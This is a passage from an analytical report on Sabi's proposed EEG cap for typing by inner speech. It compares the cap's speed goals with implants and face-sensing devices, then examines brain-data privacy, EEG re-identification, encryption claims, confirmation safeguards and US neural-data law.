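A keystroke predictor might still be useful for making a computer respond slightly sooner, or for offering a better suggestion before the user looks for one. But the user would still need the keyboard that Sabi hopes to replace.

### How fast implants are

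Until 2023, even implants fell short of 30 words a minute. Wilson (2026), in *Chasing silent speech*, lists three milestones from research on paralysed people:

| Year | What the person attempted | Characters a minute | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Moving a cursor to letters | 40 | 8 |
| 2021 | Writing by hand | 90 | 18 |
| 2023 | Speaking | 310 | 62 |

Implants that decode speech can produce text faster than those that decode handwriting because people speak much faster than they write. The 2023 system, by Willett and others, had a vocabulary of 125,000 words but got almost a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, Card and others reduced the word error rate to 2.5 percent with a vocabulary of the same size. Mantegna and colleagues note that people transcribing recorded speech in standard tests typically get 5 to 10 percent of words wrong. The participant in Card's study held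 conversations at about 32 words a minute, so someone with an implant has already reached the speed that Sabi wants.

Some of the progress has come from software alone. Yang and colleagues describe a shared test in which every team decodes the same recordings of attempted speech, so a better score can't come from better electrodes or a more suitable participant. One combination of models lowered the word error rate to 5.68 percent, and another reached 5.10 percent after its developers trained part of it on recordings from other tasks and other species.

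Implants require surgery, which rules them out for a mass market and for many patients, since the people who need such a system most are often the least able to undergo an operation. Each of the leading speech systems was also trained on data from a single person, so a new user has to supply new training data.

These results come from attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues found word error rates of 26 to 54 percent for inner speech with a large vocabulary, which would mean about 8 to 16 mistakes in 30 words.

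### Reading the face instead of the brain

People can write silently with a device that doesn't read the brain. AlterEgo uses sensors on the skin to pick up nerve and muscle signals in the face and throat as the wearer silently forms words. These signals don't have to cross the skull, and the wearer can compose at a pace closer to speaking than to spelling.

An early AlterEgo prototype had a median accuracy of 92 percent, a figure Nalborczyk and colleagues cited in their study of muscle signals. With ten equally likely words, that accuracy would convey about 2.7 bits per word, so a wearer who formed one word a second would exceed 150 bits a minute. But Nalborczyk and colleagues' own experiment suggested that people differ in how much their muscles move when they speak silently, so AlterEgo may need wearers to form the words slightly with their mouths or learn to produce a consistent signal.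 It also puts hardware on the face, which people may accept less readily than a cap.

Tacit, which introduced its headphones in December 2026, switched from electrodes to radio sensing. Wilson, one of its founders, describes four years of work on face patches that recorded muscle activity before the abrupt change. The wearer mouths words silently. Sensors of this kind generally send out weak radio waves and measure the reflections, which change as the jaw, lips and tongue move, and a model learns which changes go with which words.

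Wilson, one of Tacit's founders, did a doctorate in a laboratory that developed brain implants, and at first found his future co-founder Tyler's idea of decoding speech without surgery far-fetched. Tyler had a personal reason for pursuing it, because typing had given him carpal tunnel syndrome and voice dictation had then strained his voice. The founders had worked on decoding speech from the brain, but chose to record from the face in search of a stronger signal. Their choice is some evidence against EEG, though it doesn't prove that EEG can't work, and they have a product to sell.

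Mouthing has advantages over thinking as a way to type. The movements are large, other people can film the lips to check which words the wearer meant, and a stray thought or a song in the head produces no text unless the wearer mouths it. However, onlookers can see the lips move, and eating or talking to someone interferes with typing. People with a paralysed face could not use the headphones. A cap that read inner speech would give them a way to type that neither AlterEgo nor Tacit can offer.

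### Choosing from a screen

EEG can support fast communication if the user selects from options on a screen. In ChatBCI-Assist, the user makes these selections through EEG, and a language model helps turn them into text. In systems of this kind, the options usually flash or flicker, and the brain's response shows which one the user is paying attention to.

In Ming and colleagues' experiment with 200 flickering options, the decoder was right 87 percent of the time after half a second of signal from 66 electrodes, which conveys about 6.1 bits per choice. Allowing another half-second for the eyes to move to the next option, the rate would be about 366 bits a minute, more than twice what Sabi's target requires. EEG can therefore send information quickly through the skull as long as the signal is strong and repeatable.

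If each option is a letter, 60 choices a minute produce only 60 characters, or 12 words. Most of the capacity goes unused, because a choice among 200 options can carry more than 7 bits and a letter in English text needs only about one. A language model can fill the options not used for letters with likely words, so that one choice supplies a whole word. But the user then has to find the right word, which may take longer than selecting it.

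Longer suggestions make the speed look even better. If the language model drafts eight ten-word replies and the user takes six seconds to pick one, the system produces 100 words a minute, although the user contributes only 3 bits per reply. This may be exactly what someone wants when confirming an appointment, but to say something the model did not predict, they would have to go back to selecting letters.

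Such a system also requires the user to look at a screen, and flickering lights can be tiring. If the user can move their eyes freely, an eye-tracking camera could often do the same job without EEG. ChatBCI-Assist and similar systems therefore make most sense for people who can't point, speak or control their gaze reliably but can still attend to the options.

### Two hard problems at once

The table below sets the methods beside Sabi's target. A dash marks a method without a comparable figure.

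| Method | What the user does | Hardware | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabi's target | Speaks silently in the mind | EEG cap | 30 words a minute | – |
| Imagined digits | Imagines the digit on a screen | MEG scanner | 40 digits a minute | 77% of digits |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | Types from memory | MEG scanner | About 150 characters a minute | 29% of characters |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | Types from memory | EEG cap, 64 electrodes | About 140 characters a minute | 65% of characters |
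| Brain2Qwerty, second version | Types from memory | MEG scanner | The typist's own pace | 39% of words |
| Speech implant, 2024 | Tries to speak | Electrodes in the brain | About 32 words a minute | 2.5% of words |
| Typing implant | Tries to move the fingers | Electrodes in the brain | Up to 22 words a minute | Under 2% of words |
| Inner-speech implant | Speaks silently in the mind | Electrodes in the brain | – | 26–54% of words |
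| AlterEgo | Silently forms words | Sensors on the face and throat | – | 8% in an early test |
| Tacit | Mouths words | Headphones with radio sensors | – | – |
| Selection by gaze | Looks at one of 200 options | EEG cap, 66 electrodes | About 60 choices a minute | 13% of choices |

Sabi wants to decode inner speech, the most difficult thing for a user to transmit, from scalp EEG, one of the weakest ways of recording it. Inner speech decoded from electrodes in the brain still had errors in at least a quarter of the words when the vocabulary was large, and typing decoded from an EEG cap had almost two-thirds of the letters wrong. Sabi has far more recording time per person than either experiment and plans many more sensors, so it may improve on both results. But its device would have to overcome the weakness of both inner speech and the scalp signal while producing a word every two seconds.

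## Who can read the brain data

The cap would record its wearer's brain activity for hours a day even if it typed badly. Sabi's last premise, that it can keep the data private, therefore matters whether or not the other five hold. Stored recordings also become riskier over time, because those that no software can turn into words today may become readable as decoders improve.

### From the sensor to the training set

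Sabi has not said publicly which parts of the processing happen in the hat, on the wearer's phone or computer, and in the cloud. The table shows the path a recording would take in a design that uses all three.

| Stage | What exists there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and chip | Raw voltages | Anyone who controls the hat's software |
| Phone or computer | The signal and the decoded text | The wearer, anyone who unlocks the device, malicious software |
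| Connection to the cloud | Encrypted data | Holders of the key; others can see only when the hat sends data and how much |
| Cloud storage | Whatever the device uploaded | Holders of the key, which may include Sabi, and anyone who steals the key or obtains it by court order |
| Training set | Recordings with labels | Sabi's engineers and anyone they share it with |
| After deletion | Backups and the trained model | Whoever still has them |

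Anyone the wearer sends decoded text to also has a copy of it, whether that is the recipient of a chat message or another company whose AI assistant the wearer uses.

Encrypting the upload doesn't protect the first two stages, where an attacker could take the signal before it is encrypted. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* that the software on BCI devices has an "enormous and unguarded attack surface". Madhavapeddy's group found more than 300 vulnerabilities in its first study of the subject, in 2022. These findings are a reason to want outsiders to test Sabi's software, though they don't show that it is insecure.

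Sabi could erase a wearer's recordings from its servers, but a model trained on them would keep what it had learned. The only sure way to remove that is to retrain the model without those recordings. There is a legal precedent for requiring a company to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

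### Signal, text and inference

A leak of decoded text would do the most immediate harm, since anyone can read it, but the wearer at least knows roughly what it contains. The raw signal is harder to read but reveals more, because whoever has it can decode it again with better software or analyse it for something unrelated to typing. Deleting the text therefore protects the wearer very little if the signal is kept.

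An inference is a conclusion about the wearer based on the signal, such as "tired" or "anxious". Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that EEG can reveal alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety, and that companies already sell scores for them. The law firm Cooley (2025) lists other possible uses, including monitoring pupils' engagement in class and adapting advertisements to a viewer's response. It also gives a hypothetical example in which police look for a suspect's brain response to a murder weapon.

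Inferring states such as tiredness is much easier than reading words, because these states change slowly. Even if Sabi's cap failed to produce usable text, an employer could still use its data to see which workers were tired after lunch. Health conditions are harder to infer. Hemispheric's 15-minute test shows that companies see a market for measurements related to depression and Alzheimer's disease, but it isn't evidence that a typing cap could diagnose either.

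Sabi's plan to predict what wearers are about to do would create another kind of record. An ordinary keyboard registers only the keys someone presses, but a cap that predicted the next keystrokes might also store words the wearer decided not to type, such as an angry reply.

### Can EEG identify its wearer?

In 2010 Brigham and Kumar identified people with 98.96 percent accuracy from EEG recordings of more than 100 people's brain responses to something they saw. Guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time. In a separate test with imagined speech they reached 99.76 percent, but with only six people. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), which cites the larger test, adds that identification can become harder within days. If the known and unknown recordings come from the same session, a model can also score well by detecting that day's electrode placement.

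Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) ran a tougher test in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, using 6,007 recording sessions from 345 people on three types of laboratory headset. They trained a network to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart, then checked whether a new recording matched a person's earlier ones. The equal error rate, at which the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person, was 6.7 percent after a day and 14.3 percent after a year. Using four seconds of signal instead of one cut the errors by about 40 percent.

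Those error rates are too high for brain data to unlock a device securely, but low enough for it to help identify the person in an unnamed recording. If someone compared such a recording with those of 1,000 strangers a year later, about 143 would match by mistake. Among the 100 volunteers Sabi reportedly recorded, the same error rate would narrow the search to about 15 people, and knowing the wearer's age or home town might then be enough to identify them. Removing sensors would offer little protection. When Fallahi and colleagues reduced the number of channels from 93 to 14, 7 and 4, errors rose relatively little.

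A general-purpose brain model doesn't automatically identify people this well. *NeuroShield* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 47.16 percent for LaBraM, a foundation model for EEG, where guessing would give 50 percent. Further training on the task lowered it to 31.25 percent. The researchers chose LaBraM because the terms of a higher-ranked model, REVE, do not permit biometric identification, though those terms wouldn't stop a thief from using REVE that way.

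### What Sabi has promised

In April 2026 Sabi said that it used end-to-end encryption for data going to the cloud, that it trained its model on encrypted rather than raw data, and that it was auditing its systems with outside neurosecurity experts. It has since said that future features such as BrainLLM would rely on encrypted local processing.

In a messaging app, "end-to-end" encryption means that only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In Sabi's case the company may itself be the recipient, and it has not said publicly who holds the keys. If Sabi's servers hold a key, the encryption keeps out eavesdroppers and perhaps the hosting company, but Sabi can read the recordings. If only the wearer holds the key, Sabi can't read the recordings, and it can't train on them by any ordinary method.

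An audit could answer that question, but its findings, its scope and the names of the experts don't appear to be public. The promise of local processing is easier to believe, because a language model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone. Local processing would keep a wearer's questions and answers off Sabi's servers, as long as the device doesn't upload the recordings later for training. It wouldn't protect recordings that Sabi already has.

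Other neurotechnology companies set a low standard for protecting brain data. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit, reviewed the user agreements and privacy policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that their products were unlikely to come with any restriction on how the companies could use or sell neural data (STAT, 2024). The implant company Paradromics makes a more specific commitment in its privacy policy. It uses neural signals only as needed to provide its services, unless the person opts in to other uses where the law requires consent. But the policy counts device development as one of those services, and a similar clause would let Sabi train on customers' recordings by default.

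### What training on encrypted data could mean

The most literal reading is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, a wearer hides the voltages 5 and 7 by adding the secret numbers 31 and 58, and sends 36 and 65. The server adds these and returns 101. The wearer subtracts 89, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets the correct total, 12, without the server seeing either voltage.

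Training also requires an enormous number of multiplications, which are slow in real schemes. Computing on encrypted data is often thousands of times slower than computing on plain data. At a thousandfold slowdown, a training run that normally takes a month would take 83 years. The protection is strong, but it also depends on who holds the keys. A model trained on encrypted recordings is itself encrypted, and someone has to decrypt it before a cap can use it normally. If Sabi holds one key for everything, it could decrypt the recordings as well.

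Protected hardware requires far less computation, and the slowdown is usually modest. The recordings stay encrypted in storage. A sealed-off part of a processor decrypts them and trains the model on the raw signal, while preventing other software on the machine from reading them. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so an outsider can check that the program doesn't copy the recordings elsewhere. But wearers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

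Sabi may instead be training on transformed signals, in which case the hat or phone would turn each recording into a list of numbers useful for decoding and upload only that list. Aziz, Chhaglani and colleagues (2024) split a neural network this way in *Hardware-Assisted Privacy-Preserving Multi-Channel EEG Computational Headwear*, sending the output of an intermediate layer to the cloud. This takes little computation and reduces the upload, but the result is not encrypted, so anyone who obtains the numbers can analyse them without a key. *NeuroPriv* (2026) therefore treats it as a leak if an attacker can predict a person's identity or another private attribute from the released features, even though the raw EEG never left the device.

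*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) measured such leaks in the output of three foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. A simple decoder could partly recover the strength of different brain rhythms, even for people whose recordings the attacker had not trained on. The recovery was well short of complete, and Tai did not reconstruct any raw recording, but even partial recovery matters because one would use these rhythms to estimate tiredness. Attackers could identify only people whose recordings they already had. Adding noise made people harder to identify but left much of the information about rhythms in place. No defence that Tai tested removed that information while keeping the output useful.

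Other defences have done better on narrower goals. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues used a neural network to alter EEG recordings so that people were substantially harder to re-identify but software could still recognise sleep stages (*Bridging Privacy and Utility*, 2025). The defence in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) protects one summary of the signal, which describes how the sensors' readings vary together, but attackers who analyse the released signal in another way can still identify people to a substantial degree.

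Adding noise to EEG data to hide the wearer's identity is less suited to inner speech than to sleep. Sleep stages produce large, slow rhythms that remain detectable after a good deal of distortion. EEG differs much more between people than between silently spoken words, so noise heavy enough to hide the wearer would probably make the words unreadable first. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026), which adds calibrated noise to features from clinical recordings, found that the amount and type of noise strongly affected how useful the data remained.

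None of the three methods matches Sabi's statement well. Homomorphic encryption fits the phrase "encrypted instead of raw" exactly, but it is the least practical for a training set as large as Sabi's. Protected hardware does use encryption, but the model still learns from raw data. A transformed signal is no longer raw, but it isn't encrypted. Sabi more likely uses one of the last two, which would give a wearer very different protection.

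### Sentences the wearer did not mean to send

Even good encryption would not protect a wearer whose cap sends a private thought to a colleague, because the cap would be working as designed and the colleague would be authorised to read it.

The implant study described earlier tested a silent password as a start signal. Even a password that works perfectly has a privacy drawback, because the cap has to analyse inner speech continuously to detect it. The private words stay off the screen, but the signals behind them still reach the chip and perhaps the cloud. A physical switch on the brim could cut the power to the sensors, so that private moments would not be recorded. Most people could use a switch, but someone who is paralysed might need a helper or a signal from the eyes.

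A confirmation step comes after decoding. The cap shows the sentence, and the wearer approves it before it goes anywhere. Only this method catches a word the wearer considered and rejected, or a fluent sentence that the language model made up. How much it slows the wearer depends on how they confirm. At 30 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes 20 seconds. A tap on the phone adds about a second, which reduces the speed to nearly 29 words a minute. A silent "yes" that takes 15 seconds to detect reliably would reduce it to 17. Rejected text has still appeared on a screen, where someone else may see it, and the device has to discard it properly.

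The implant researchers also trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, which Sabi can't do because its cap relies on inner speech. Sabi could try to train a decoder that accepts deliberate sentences and ignores only spontaneous inner speech. The brain-scanning study by Hurlburt and colleagues offers some support for this, since inner speech produced on request and spontaneous inner speech showed different patterns of activity. But collecting examples would be slow, as each volunteer in that study supplied only about ten of spontaneous inner speech. The wearer also couldn't tell that the filter had failed until the message had been sent.

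A confirmation step matters even more if the cap acts on predicted intentions. *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman whose implant turned imagined piano playing into notes. It seemed to Smith as if the piano was playing by itself. This is harmless when the output is "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", but it could be harmful when the output is an email.

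For most wearers, a switch and a tap would together solve much of the problem using existing technology. They would also make the cap a little less effortless than Sabi has described.

### What the law asks of a cap sold in California

Cooley counted four states that regulated neural data by October 2025. Colorado, California and Connecticut cover it in their consumer privacy laws, and Montana covers it in its genetic privacy law.

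California's SB 1223, in force since January 2025, made neural data a category of "sensitive personal information". The category covers information obtained by measuring central or peripheral nervous system activity, but not information inferred from non-neural data. An estimate of tiredness based on EEG would seem to qualify, but one based on typing speed would not. A company covered by the law must tell buyers what data it collects and why, give them access to that data, and delete it on request, with some exceptions. Buyers can also limit the use of sensitive information to what the product needs. California doesn't generally require the company to get consent before recording.

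The law may not apply to Sabi at first. It covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it. Investment doesn't count as revenue. If the cap cost $500, Sabi would have to sell more than 53,000 caps a year to reach the revenue threshold.

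Connecticut's amendment, in force since July 2026, could apply to Sabi sooner if the company sells there, because it covers businesses that process sensitive data regardless of their size. It requires consent. Colorado's law does too, but it covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, which isn't necessary for turning imagined speech into text. Montana requires express consent. A company that sells across the country would find it simplest to ask every buyer for consent.

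The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it ordinarily doesn't cover a company that sells hats. The lawyer Kristen Mathews points out in Cooley's *As Scientists Show They Can Read Inner Speech, Brain Implant ‘Pioneers’ Fight* (2025) that research volunteers may also lack its protection. The FTC can still act against deceptive claims. If Sabi falsely told customers that it trained only on encrypted data, the agency could pursue it without a special law on brain data.

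The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules. It would not itself impose duties on a company like Sabi. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. The recommendation isn't binding, and the United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

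Yaeger (2026), in *To Use Your Brain, First Accept the Terms and Conditions*, considers existing laws inadequate for BCIs and examines a Minnesota bill, S.F. 1240, as a more complete model. Yaeger is largely concerned with mental manipulation, which is a greater risk with devices that stimulate the brain than with a cap that only records. For Sabi's customers, the more immediate problem is that they can give consent by ticking a box once, before they or the company know what a later model will be able to infer.

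### Keyboard or medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which it judges largely from what the seller claims. A cap sold for typing would ordinarily be a consumer product, but it would become a medical device if Sabi sold it to restore communication to people with paralysis or to detect depression. Claims about focus or relaxation may fall under the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products, which it mostly does not regulate.

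The distinction also affects security. Makers of internet-connected medical devices that need FDA review must show how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, and the FDA can ask for evidence that the device works. Sabi avoids both requirements by selling the cap as a keyboard. A paralysed person could still buy one, but without FDA assurance that it reads their words accurately or keeps them secure.
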